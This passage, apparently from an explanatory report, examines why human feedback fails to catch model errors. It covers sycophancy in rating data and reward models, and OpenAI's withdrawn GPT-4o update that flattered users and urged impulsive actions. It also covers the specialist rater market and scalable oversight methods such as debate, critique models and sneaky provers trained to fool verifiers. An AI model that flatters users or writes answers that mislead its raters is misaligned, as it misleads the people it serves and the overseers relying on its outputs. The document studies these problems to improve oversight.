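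Bhattacharjee and colleagues call these preferences weak. The two answers were most often equally agreeable, and the preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right. They conclude that the data don't support a simple story in which raters teach models to flatter people.

Weak preferences can still matter once a developer trains on them. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of comparisons in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. In the earlier calculation, a slightly smaller majority, 56 to 44, could produce a model that almost always gives the wrong answer. The comparison overstates the danger because much of the agreement here was deserved. But as Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out, a model rewarded for agreeing with valid claims could learn to agree with invalid ones too.

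Shapira and colleagues tested this second step and found that a bias towards agreement was common in reward models and predicted whether training would make a policy more sycophantic. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, set just high enough to stop sycophancy from increasing. Applying the penalty again requires someone or something that can judge when the user is wrong.

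Sycophancy also has sources other than ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on scores from an automatic judge whose instructions stressed values such as empathy and social harmony, chosen because they seemed likely to encourage agreement. The model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than one trained with instructions that played those values down. In a separate test of 14 models, putting a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points without any further training.

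### Paid raters and users' clicks

The table also suggests a difference between people who rate answers as a job and people who react to answers they asked for. When the user made a wrong claim about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena's users favoured agreement by 23.4 points, compared with 3.4 for the crowdworkers. The users' preference for agreement rose from 7.8 points on low-stakes claims to 16.3 on high-stakes ones, while the crowdworkers' fell from 12.5 to 2.9. The prompts and the models differed too, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the people.

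There are good reasons to expect one, though. A paid rater usually judges someone else's conversation, follows written instructions and may have their work checked. A user who clicks a thumbs-up button is often reacting to advice about their own plans or beliefs, and nobody has asked them to verify anything. Users know things about their own situation that no rater could, and a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But a thumbs-up can't show whether the answer was correct or the user just liked hearing it.

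In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on these clicks to an update of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. It completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together caused this by weakening its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought the data from users' clicks had probably amplified the shift. A few days earlier, it had said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it focused too much on short-term feedback. It hasn't published an experiment that separates the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes, and doesn't say how much of the main reward came from paid raters. The case is therefore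 good evidence that optimising for users' approval can go wrong in a real product, but not much evidence about paid raters. Chandna and colleagues likewise accept that training on user feedback has led to misleading behaviour in practice, and doubt only that the experiment by Wen and colleagues shows the same for paid raters.

The checks before release had the same weakness as the training. OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users and measured their clicks, their preferences between answers and how much they used the product. The results looked good, which isn't surprising, since training had rewarded some of the same reactions. The update also did well on OpenAI's automatic tests, but none of them measured sycophancy.

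Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each model before release, had said that the updated model's behaviour felt slightly off. They had no measurement to support this, and the company released the update because users liked it. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases based on such judgements, even when tests with users look good.

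## Why are qualified raters hard to find?

The raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment were freelancers and students. A developer who wants raters to miss fewer errors can look for people who know more. AI companies now do this on a large scale through recruiting firms, which report a shortage of specialists, although some specialists say they can't get enough work.

### From crowd workers to specialists

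Christiano and colleagues' raters needed no special expertise. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data company. By late 2025, Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing were signing up bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors, some for hundreds of dollars an hour, according to Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025). Handshake, a job site for students and graduates, offers its users similar work.

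Mercor began in 2023 as a general recruitment company and is now among the largest of these firms. Its customers ask most often for software engineers, followed by specialists in finance, medicine and law, according to Gold's February 2026 CNN report, *This doctor is training AI to do her job*. Gold interviewed Alice Chiao, an emergency physician who asks a model questions as a patient or a doctor would. Mercor's specialists then grade the answers against a rubric they wrote with others in their field.

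Some developers also run their own projects. In October 2025, OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Looks to Replace the Drudgery of Junior Bankers' Workload* (2025).

Elon Musk's xAI, which employs many of its raters directly, made the most abrupt change. In September 2025 it laid off at least 500 generalist "tutors", about a third of the team, according to a Business Insider story relayed by Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025). The company said it would "immediately" make its specialist team ten times larger, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk's Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025), but didn't give the starting number. Nine months later the specialist team included "hundreds of experts", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Taps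 Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026). That would fit a tenfold rise from a few dozen. But a few days before that report, Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) had reported that xAI was no longer hiring specialists.

Advertised pay depends heavily on the field. The rates below come from Bloomberg's report on the bankers, Futurism's *Short Changed*, Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*, and PYMNTS, which cites a Bloomberg report on job listings.

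| Work | Hourly pay | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former investment bankers | $150 | October 2025 | Bloomberg Law |
| General data labelling for Meta | $21, then $16 | November 2025 | Futurism |
| Poets | up to $150 | January 2026 | Mint |
| Dermatologists | up to $250 | January 2026 | Mint |
| Generalists checking AI search results | $50 | by May 2026 | CBS News |
| Psychiatry specialists | up to $350 | by May 2026 | CBS News |
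| Software engineers | up to $120 | October 2026 | PYMNTS |
| Condensed matter physicists | $170 | October 2026 | PYMNTS |
| Civil rights attorneys | up to $400 | October 2026 | PYMNTS |

Many of these figures are maximums, and the ranges are wide. Mercor advertises $60 to $150 an hour for most legal work and $110 to $250 for physicians, according to the Swedish business site Dagens PS. Mercor has given its average pay as $105, $111 and about $125 at different times, and nobody outside the company seems to have checked these averages. Its summary of data from job sites gives an average of $31 for all AI trainers. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) mentions a radiologist who earned about as much in an hour as another contractor did in a week.

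Pay for general raters has fallen. Mercor ended a Meta project, which had employed about 5,000 people at its peak, and offered contractors very similar work for 24% less. Business Insider reported at the time that rates were dropping across the major firms. This suggests that developers can easily replace general raters and that any shortage is among specialists.

### Is there a shortage?

Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, told Fast Company that AI companies want three to four times as much expert work as Mercor can supply, according to Dagens PS. Foody has an interest in saying this, because investors pay more for a company with far more demand than it can meet. He also didn't say at what price demand exceeds supply. A firm that could sell four times as much work at current rates would normally raise its pay to attract more people.

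The Turkish news site Bianet reports that Mercor also claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants. Bianet quotes Reddit users who say they have PhDs and applied without ever getting a contract. These posts are weak evidence because they are anonymous and nobody has checked the users' qualifications. The low acceptance rate is also partly advertising, because it makes Mercor look selective to AI companies.

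Qualified raters can be scarce even when companies reject most applicants. A hospital that needs a radiologist can get 1,000 applications from people in other jobs and still have a vacancy. Mercor has paid $250 for each successful referral, which encourages people to share its listings far beyond the specialists it needs.

Mercor's contractors appear to work about eight hours a week on average. The company pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. That is about $133 each per day, or a little over one hour's work at the average rate of $111 to $125 an hour. If half of them were willing to work twice as long, Mercor could increase its supply by 50% without recruiting anyone.

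Some qualified raters can't work longer hours. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más "escuchado" por Milei* describes a hospital paediatrician who works 50 to 60 hours a week, plus about 10 for Mercor on her days off. Others want more hours but run out of tasks. A communications specialist whom Bianet calls Victoria went from 20 paid hours a week on one AI project to three hours in her last two weeks, after the number of people on the project tripled. Bianet doesn't name the firm that hired her.

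Qualified raters are hard to find partly because it is hard to match them to projects. Fortune (2026) reports that Mercor's projects last weeks or months. A project that needs tax lawyers in March can't use the physicists who are free that month, and by the time it needs physicists, some of them have taken other work. Demand can then exceed supply in one field while qualified people in another have no work. Longer contracts across several projects would help, but a developer who doesn't know which skills its next model will lack has little reason to offer them.

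### How to recognise an expert

Expertise is also hard to prove. A recruiter checking whether someone understands condensed matter physics faces much the same problem as a rater judging an answer about it. According to the investment research site Contrary Research, Mercor built a tool that interviews applicants on video for 20 minutes. Bianet says that such tools also analyse a candidate's pacing and enunciation, which reveal as little about knowledge as a confident tone does in a model's answer. But a school social worker told El Cronista that the software asked detailed questions about a case she had handled, much as her human supervisors would.

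Suppose 1,000 people apply and only 10 are experts in the field. An interview that passes 80% of the experts and 1% of everyone else would admit 8 experts and about 10 others. The acceptance rate would be 1.8%, within Mercor's range, but more than half of the people admitted would be unqualified. The firm would also turn away two experts, who would have reason to complain.

Checking licences would help with doctors and lawyers, but no licence covers knowledge of a particular Python library. Credentials also don't guarantee good judgement, as the disagreements among the scientists in Kim and colleagues' study suggest. The subtitle of Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work* describes "knowing what good looks like" as the scarcest resource. Foody's company sells that knowledge and so has an interest in calling it scarce, but a degree certificate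 can't prove that someone has it.

Working conditions may also drive away the people developers most want. Victoria left after a little over two months because she thought her time was better spent looking for consulting work. Another contractor told Bianet that a project he had worked on for two years ended with an unexpected email. In April 2026, Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid waiting time and invasive screen monitoring. Specialists with other well-paid options can leave most easily, so those who stay longest may be the ones who most need the money.

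Not everyone has had this experience. The social worker earns as much from 20 hours of AI work as from 40 hours in her main job, and a physician told Fast Company that Mercor's hourly pay matches his salary. These accounts most likely conflict because many educated people want this work, while proven specialists in the right field have few hours to spare. It is unclear how many more hours developers would buy, because the only public estimate is Foody's.

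### What careful ratings cost

Code reviewers in McAleese and colleagues' study spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. At $120 an hour, one review costs $100, and 100,000 reviews cost $10 million. A second opinion on every answer doubles this to $20 million. If the two raters disagree 27% of the time, as InstructGPT's raters did, a third opinion on the disputed answers adds $2.7 million.

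The developer pays more than the rater receives. Fortune (2025) reports that Mercor kept roughly 30% of its first client's fee. More recent figures are consistent with a similar share: payouts of $4 million a day come to about $1.5 billion a year, and Mercor's annualised revenue passed $2 billion in June 2026. With a 30% fee, a review that pays the rater $100 costs the developer $143, and two reviews for each of 100,000 answers cost about $29 million.

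A large developer can afford this. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025) cites a TIME estimate that each leading AI company spends about $1 billion a year on data from people. Lu writes for a company that sells recruitment software, so the figure deserves some caution, but if it is roughly right, $29 million is about 3% of that budget. If attorneys were paid $400 an hour, the bill would be about $95 million, or nearly 10%. Comparing two answers could also take twice as long as reviewing one.

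Raters' available time can be a tighter limit than the cost of hiring them. At 50 minutes each, 100,000 reviews take about 83,000 hours. If each rater works eight hours a week, the developer needs 200 raters for a year, or about 1,300 raters to finish in eight weeks. There are easily enough Python programmers for either schedule. But if only 100 people understand a subject well enough to judge the answers, and all of them take part, the same work takes two years, by which time the model that wrote the answers would be out of date.

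### Why qualified people give poor ratings

A rater who is able to spot an error may still miss it under time pressure. On Victoria's project, the client sharply reduced the time allowed for each task, and contractors weren't paid for tasks that ran over. Someone halfway through a difficult review then has to hurry, finish it without pay or give up. A fixed fee per task creates similar pressure. At $100 per review, a rater earns $120 an hour by spending 50 minutes on each one and $240 an hour by spending 25.

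Paying by the hour removes the reward for rushing but encourages people to work slowly. Mercor therefore makes its contractors install time-tracking software. If a firm also sets a target time for each task and drops workers who exceed it, workers again have a reason to rush.

Hurried raters are likely to approve too many answers, because someone who stops before finding a flaw usually has no reason to reject the answer. In the earlier example of a plain correct answer and a polished wrong one, raters who miss the error prefer the wrong answer 80% of the time. If raters notice the error 60% of the time, they choose the correct answer in 68% of comparisons. If halving their time halves the rate at which they notice it, they choose the correct answer in only 44%, and the same specialists would then train the model towards the wrong one.

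Unclear instructions can do harm even without time pressure. Victoria said the rubrics on her project kept changing and team leaders rarely answered questions about faulty tasks. Two experts who follow different versions of a rubric may disagree about an answer they understand equally well. Victoria also said people worried about losing their place over a single poorly rated task. If a firm checks raters by comparing their verdicts, an expert who notices a flaw that everyone else missed looks unreliable, so worried raters have a reason to choose the verdict they expect others to give.

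These accounts show how working conditions could lower the quality of ratings, but they don't measure the effect. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which specialists rated the same answers under different pay and time limits. Researchers could run one fairly easily by planting bugs in the answers.

It is also hard to tell how common false credentials are, because no recruiting firm appears to publish the share of its raters who turn out to lack the qualifications they claimed. The effect on ratings could be large. In the example with 8 experts and 10 others, if the experts notice an error 60% of the time and the others never do, the average across all 18 is about 27%, which is lower than the experts' rate under the shorter time limit.

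### Raters who ask a model

Raters can also have a chatbot do the rating. A Mercor spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal, in the article Mint republished, that the company had caught some contractors using AI to critique AI. She didn't say how many, and there seems to be no published figure for how often specialist raters do this.

Researchers have better figures for crowd workers who write text. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 30% to 40% of them relied on language models, and a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a platform for research and data work, admitted using one for open-ended questions. In the paper's own survey, which ran from August 2025 to March 2026, 44 of 100 researchers with experience of collecting such text said they had seen signs of language model use. The share was 60%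 among those with more than five years' experience, perhaps because they had run more studies or knew better what to look for.

The survey's 44% is the share of researchers who noticed any AI use, so it doesn't show how many workers used AI. The other figures come from people paid to write, and specialists who grade answers at $150 an hour may behave differently. Higher pay gives them more to lose, but it also makes cheating more profitable. General and specialist platforms are becoming less distinct, since experts now make up 30% of Prolific's participants, according to PYMNTS.

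AI use is harder to detect in ratings than in text. The 44 researchers most often mentioned two signs of it, a writing style typical of AI and unusually fast completion (63.6% each). A choice between two answers has no writing style, and a rater can wait a few minutes before submitting it. Developers can ask raters to explain their choices in writing, but Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably distinguish people's free-text answers from those written with a model's help. Strict enforcement also risks punishing honest people. Dagens PS mentions a worker who said a platform had closed their account for alleged cheating, which they denied, while still owing them $3,000 for their work.

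Raters who use AI aren't necessarily less accurate. On science questions like those in GPQA, a rater without the relevant expertise would do better by copying a recent model's answer than by searching the web. But the developer could have asked the model directly for far less than $100, and has paid for an independent check without getting one. If the chatbot makes the same mistake as the policy, the developer would record the chatbot's approval as a human judgment, and two raters who asked the same chatbot would appear to agree independently.

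### A better model leaves fewer people to check it

Suppose 2,000 people specialise in a field. If a model does a task better than 90% of them, at most 200 can outdo it, and that number falls to 20 once the model beats 99%. Those 20 are likely to have demanding jobs already, and AI companies may want to hire them as researchers.

More than 20 people may still be able to check the model's work because, as with a sudoku, checking an answer can be easier than finding it. Chiao told Gold that the model sometimes gives answers she wouldn't have thought of, but she can still see when an answer is misleading, alarmist or unsafe. The number of specialists who can check an answer depends on the task, and only a few people may be able to follow a new proof.

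The expertise needed to train a model can rise quickly. According to Dagens PS, Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who trains models for Surge AI, writes problems that he is convinced no model will solve for two years, gives them to the latest ChatGPT, and gets an answer half an hour later. If the model solves a problem, he has to invent a harder one to find its next weakness, and each time fewer mathematicians can do that.

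Errors also become more expensive to find as they get rarer and subtler. If 10% of answers are wrong and raters notice 60% of the errors, a developer pays for about 17 reviews per error found, or about $1,700 at $100 per review. If only 1% are wrong and raters notice 30% of the errors, finding one takes about 333 reviews, or about $33,000.

False alarms then become a problem too. Suppose raters catch 30% of wrong answers but also reject 5% of correct ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 10 of them wrong, they would reject 3 wrong answers and about 50 correct ones. A developer who trained on those rejections without checking them would mostly penalise correct answers. Specialists who were useful for an earlier model can therefore do more harm than good for a later one, even though they know just as much.

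### What higher pay can fix

Money can relieve much of the present shortage. Mercor's payouts rose from more than $1 million a day in February 2026 to more than $4 million by August, so it bought far more work within six months. Part of the increase may have gone to higher rates, though Malone (2026) was still earning $100 an hour or more for specialist work in November, according to *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*. A developer can also pay for the time a careful review takes, including any overruns.

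Better proof of expertise is affordable too. A firm could pay each candidate $480 for a four-hour trial on answers with planted errors, at $120 an hour, and pay a trusted specialist $100 to mark it. Testing 600 candidates to find 200 good raters would cost about $350,000, a small part of a $14 million project. The trial would test whether candidates notice errors, which is what the developer needs to know, regardless of how well they speak in an interview.

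Higher pay adds raters more slowly in a field with too few specialists. *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (Advisor Perspectives, 2026) reports that Foody wants to increase Mercor's pool of about 30,000 contractors "by many orders of magnitude". Two orders of magnitude would be 3 million people, which is possible across all the professions but not in a subject that 100 people understand. Higher pay could attract students to that subject, but they would need years of training. Longreads' summary of an investigation by the journalist Josh Dzieza also notes that workers' skills take years to acquire, and that workers may be able to sell them only until a model can imitate them.

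Higher pay doesn't help when nobody knows enough to judge an answer. A developer can pay a mathematician to spend a month on a model's proof, or pay ten to study it together. If they still can't tell whether the proof is right, raising their pay from $170 to $400 an hour won't change that. They would need another way to check the proof, or help understanding it.

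## Can AI assistance help people judge answers beyond their own ability?

Another model could help a rater understand a proof or any other answer. For the median function that fails on lists of even length, the model could supply the list 1, 2, 3, 4 and its correct median, 2.5. The rater can then confirm the median by averaging 2 and 3, run the function once on that list, and reject the function because its output is wrong.

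Researchers call methods like this scalable oversight, because they should keep working as models take on tasks that people can't judge alone. They depend on checking a criticism being easier than finding the flaw, an assumption that *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) states openly. Leike extends the idea in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reasoning that if judging an answer is easier than writing it, judging an assistant's comment on the answer should be easier still, and a second assistant could help with that.

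The assumption is plausible for the median function, but whether it holds depends on what the assistant writes. If the assistant wrongly claimed that the function fails on lists with repeated numbers, the rater could check by running it on such a list. If the assistant claimed that the sorting step makes the result unreliable, the rater would have no specific case to test and would need to know something about sorting.

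### Testing a method on people who know less

Researchers can only tell whether an assistant improves people's verdicts if they know which verdicts are right, and nobody knows that for a task beyond everyone's ability. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra suggested practising on tasks that are beyond only some people's ability. Researchers pick a task that the model does better than one group of people and worse than another. Cotra called the method sandwiching because the model's ability falls between that of the two groups. The less capable group supervises the model with whatever aid is being tested. The experts contribute nothing, including training data, until they grade the result.

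Cotra's example was medical advice. GPT-3 was trained on far more text about illness than any doctor could read, along with a lot of nonsense. Cotra asked whether people without medical training could get it to give only the good advice, without asking a doctor or opening a medical textbook. If doctors then approved the advice, the method would have worked without their help. Researchers could repeat the exercise with better methods until one worked reliably at the first attempt, and then use that method where there are no experts to ask.

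One reader of Cotra's post was sceptical because businesses have faced this problem for centuries. For example, a business owner who knows no law hires a lawyer who doesn't know exactly what the owner wants. The reader expected that an owner who also knew the law would get a much better contract.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a first, simplified experiment. Participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and answer keys replaced the experts. One task used specialised exam questions. The other limited participants' time rather than their knowledge, giving them five minutes to answer a question about a story of about 5,000 words, which takes 15 to 30 minutes to read.

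People using the chatbot scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone on both tasks, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The chatbot often made mistakes, so participants had to question it, compare its replies and use their own judgement. But only five people did each task, on 100 questions, and the researchers excluded the top scorer from each, so the results describe eight people in total. The excluded participants scored 84% unaided on the exam questions and 89% on the stories, while the other four on each task averaged 57% and 49%. Excluding them makes sense because someone who outperforms the model doesn't count as a non-expert.

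Sandwiching also stops working when it would be most useful because, as Leike points out in his talk, developers will eventually run out of people they can pay for better verdicts. He proposes two substitutes. One is tampering, which OpenAI used to test its code reviewers. The other is training models to insert flaws that are as subtle and severe as possible, then checking whether the supervised raters catch them. Neither needs an expert's verdict on the original answer, but Leike says it is quite difficult to make planted flaws look natural.

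### Written criticism

Saunders and colleagues tested the simplest aid, a list of possible flaws. Raters read a passage and a short summary of one aspect of it, then wrote down every flaw they could find. Half the time, they also saw eight criticisms written by a model, each with a score for how helpful it was likely to be, and could adopt or edit any of them.

In one of the paper's examples, a model summarised the setting of a story about a quiet king as a medieval kingdom. The criticism was that the summary should mention a video game. The story ends by naming the king as "Minecraft Steve", so a rater who had missed this detail could quickly confirm that the criticism was right.

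Raters reported flaws in 78% of the model's summaries with AI assistance, compared with 54% without it, and their average rating of the summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. More reported flaws don't necessarily mean better judgement, so the researchers also had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw. Raters found that flaw 45% of the time with assistance and 27% without it.

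The writers of the misleading summaries also judged whether the raters' other criticisms were valid. They accepted 71% of the criticisms that raters made with help and 73% of those made without it. Since aided raters made more criticisms, this implies that false ones rose too, from about 0.23 per summary to 0.39:

0.62 / 0.73 − 0.62 ≈ 0.23 and 0.96 / 0.71 − 0.96 ≈ 0.39

With the AI assistant, raters found an average of 0.96 valid criticisms per summary, up from 0.62 without it. They didn't get noticeably better or worse at telling real flaws from imaginary ones, and they still missed more than half of the flaws deliberately put in the summaries.

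An assistant can also fail to mention flaws it could have detected. Saunders and colleagues trained the same model to write answers, estimate the chance that an answer was flawed, and describe the flaw. Larger models wrote more helpful criticisms of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to criticise. But the researchers found no clear sign that the models' ability to describe flaws was catching up with their ability to detect them. If a model gives a proof a 90% chance of being wrong but can't say where the error is, the rater knows to be suspicious but not which step to check.

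The researchers first tried to measure whether criticism helped raters compare answers, which RLHF requires them to do, but found that task harder to work with. OpenAI later tested this with CriticGPT, and the results were inconclusive.

### Two models arguing

A single assistant may make a mistake that nobody contradicts. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a remedy. Two copies of a model defend different answers in front of a human judge, and training rewards the copy that persuades the judge. This can reward the copy defending a false answer for misleading the judge, but it also rewards its opponent for exposing the error. A debater could write several persuasive paragraphs defending the faulty median function, and the opponent could refute them with just the list 1, 2, 3, 4.

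Early results were discouraging. Parrish and colleagues stated their finding in the title of a 2022 paper, *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions*. Each side argued only once, so neither could reply to expose flaws in the other's argument.

Longer debates did better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had people who had read a passage debate a question about it in front of a judge who hadn't. The judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they talked to a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half of the time. In debates, nearly half of the judges' errors came from mistakes by the honest debater, which a more skilled debater would avoid. With a single adviser, about half came from the adviser hiding the relevant evidence, which a more skilled adviser would do better.

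Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges were 88% accurate after a debate, compared with 60% with neither the passage nor a debate. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, as we would expect if true claims are easier to defend.

None of these judges had the passage, but they could have understood it. A debater could settle a disagreement by quoting the right sentence, and the software in the last two studies marked which quotations were genuine. It is less clear that a quotation would help a judge who had the whole text but couldn't follow it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, using weaker language models as judges. Debate beat a single adviser on every kind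 of task when the researchers assigned the adviser a side at random. Judges also did better with debate than on their own when the debaters had a text the judges couldn't see. When the judges had the same information as the debaters, as in mathematics and logic problems, the results of this second comparison were mixed.

If a dishonest debater presents a 200-step proof with one bad step that neither side can locate, the honest debater can say that the proof must be wrong somewhere, but a debater could say the same about a valid proof. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses this problem by having one model split a claim into smaller claims and the other estimate how likely each is to be true. The paper proves that an honest debater can then win with about as much computation as its opponent, provided the conclusion doesn't depend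 on tiny differences in those estimates. This result is mathematical and doesn't come from an experiment with human judges.

### Training a model to write answers people can check

Raters would need less help if the answers were easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI researchers tried to train a model to write such answers. Leike explains the method in his talk and calls it checkability training.

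The researchers trained three models together on school mathematics problems with known answers. The "honest prover" learns to write correct solutions that convince a small model, the verifier. The "sneaky prover" learns to write wrong solutions that convince it, and the verifier learns to tell the two kinds apart. Suppose a $40 shirt is 25% off and the buyer then pays 10% tax. The sneaky prover might subtract 10% from 25%, take 15% off the original price and arrive at $34. The correct price is $33, because the tax applies to the reduced price of $30. As the verifier learns to reject such shortcuts, the honest prover has to show its steps clearly enough for a small model to follow.

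The method resembles debate, with two differences. The provers never answer each other, since the verifier sees one solution at a time and doesn't know which prover wrote it. Each prover also keeps the same role throughout, so it can develop a strategy for that role.

The researchers then gave people only 45 seconds to judge each solution, because the problems were easy. People judged solutions from later in training more accurately and quickly. This surprised Leike, since a small model had done all the checking during training. Clear steps apparently help people and small models in similar ways, at least in school mathematics.

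When the researchers trained the honest prover for correctness alone, people became less accurate at judging its solutions, and may have become slower too. Rewarding only correct final answers does not train the model to write solutions that people can follow. Raters can therefore become worse at judging a model as it gets better at the task, even if nothing in training rewarded it for fooling them. This is consistent with the results for Wen and colleagues' control policies, whose false positive rate also rose somewhat when they were trained on true correctness.

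The model trained to write checkable solutions solved noticeably fewer problems than the researchers thought it could. Leike attributes this to an avoidable design mistake, which made the model write its solution for the verifier while still working it out. He suggests letting the model think freely first and then write a clear version, but the team had not tried this. The clear version would also have to include the reasoning that actually supports the answer.

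### Does a person with an assistant beat the assistant?

By 2026, models did better than most paid raters on many tasks, so a useful assistant had to do more than make raters more accurate. An assistant that raises people's accuracy from 50% to 65% is little use to a developer if it scores 70% alone. Two studies in 2026 looked for complementarity, where people and a model together do better than either alone. The same researcher led both studies, so they are not fully independent, and both used lay raters from Prolific.

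*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared over 420 people with GPT-5-mini. On the 952 questions in the main test, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the majority vote of three people was right 49.9% of the time. The researchers then chose between the two answers to each question based on how confident the people and the model were, and this combination scored 69.3%. The gain of 0.4 points is about four questions, and the researchers estimate that a study of this size had only a 5% chance of detecting a true effect that small.

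Compared with the model, people did best at spotting deception. On one set of conversations in which an AI system might have a hidden aim, they were right 83.3% of the time and the model 81.7%. People noticed social manipulation, while the model noticed technical threats. On GPQA's specialist science questions, people scored 44.3% and the model 68.2%. According to the paper, experts might have done much better on these questions.

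In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) chose tasks where neither people nor AI had such a large lead. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. Three people voted on each question. Without help, they scored 62.5%, and Anthropic's Sonnet model scored 65.3%.

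In one condition, raters saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short explanation. The published percentages imply the following results:

| Share of questions | People without help | People with Sonnet's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| People and Sonnet both right | 49.8% | 54.6% |
| Only people right | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| Only Sonnet right | 15.5% | 10.7% |
| Both wrong | 22.0% | 27.6% |
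| People right in total | 62.5% | 61.7% |

The help barely changed people's total score, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would see almost no effect. But aided people corrected Sonnet's mistakes much less often, which removed over 40% of what they could add to Sonnet's score. If someone always picked the right answer when either the person or Sonnet had it, the combination would score 78.0% with unaided people and 72.4% with aided ones.

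This is a serious problem for RLHF because the developer pays raters to make these corrections. On a set of detailed unsafe plans, raters' accuracy fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions, while their accuracy on safe plans rose.

Shi and colleagues compared different groups of answers and do not claim to have shown that the help caused these changes. The changes also varied by task. With suggestions, accuracy was more than 30 points higher on questions about bias and fairness, but 26.3 points lower on a set of factual questions, for which the assistant had no web search.

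Reaching even the 78.0% requires knowing whose answer to trust. Across 260 ways of deciding by confidence, the result was on average 0.3 points worse than always using the better side. Confidence is too weak a signal, because Sonnet reported more confidence in a random right answer than in a random wrong one only 73% of the time. Xu and colleagues found that on questions about deception, GPT-5-mini's confidence didn't distinguish right from wrong answers at all.

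Sonnet and Google's Gemini tended to fail on the same questions. Always choosing the better of their two answers would give 74.9% accuracy, compared with 78% to 79% for choosing between either model's answers and people's. Lay raters who were less accurate than the models could still add more than a second model, if they formed their own judgments.

Both studies also tried dividing the work. A model split each question into parts, answered the parts it was confident about and left the rest to a person. In Xu and colleagues' study, this raised people's accuracy by 25 points on questions about long stories, where someone can look up one detail without reading everything. It did not help people detect deception. The model had split conversations by topic, so a person might be asked about gardening advice, but no part covered whether the AI system in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.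 On GPQA, accuracy fell by 41.7 points, though on fewer than 20 questions. How a task is split determines what the rater looks at, and a model that misunderstands a question will probably split it badly.

### False criticisms and raters who defer

Deference seems to explain much of the pattern in the table. When Sonnet ranked a wrong answer first but also listed the right one, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on a test of lying and 16% on a test of emotional understanding. The researchers had shuffled the list and hidden Sonnet's confidence, so raters couldn't have followed its ranking. The explanations may have swayed them, or the wrong answer may have looked right to both the raters and Sonnet.

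Xu and colleagues saw the same thing with GPT-5-mini. On questions where the model was unsure, showing its two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when its own answer was right. When the model's answer was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. People sometimes used a suggestion as a shortcut on tedious questions. These results fit the title of an earlier fact-checking study by Si and colleagues, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2024).

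An assistant that looks for flaws can also mislead people by rejecting correct answers. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a faulty one. The models had to say whether a program met its written requirements, without running it. On one benchmark, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct programs when asked for only a yes or no, and 73.2% when also asked to explain and fix any problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 26.2% to 36.0%. Both models also accepted fewer faulty programs with the longer prompt, so it made them stricter overall rather than better at telling correct programs from faulty ones.

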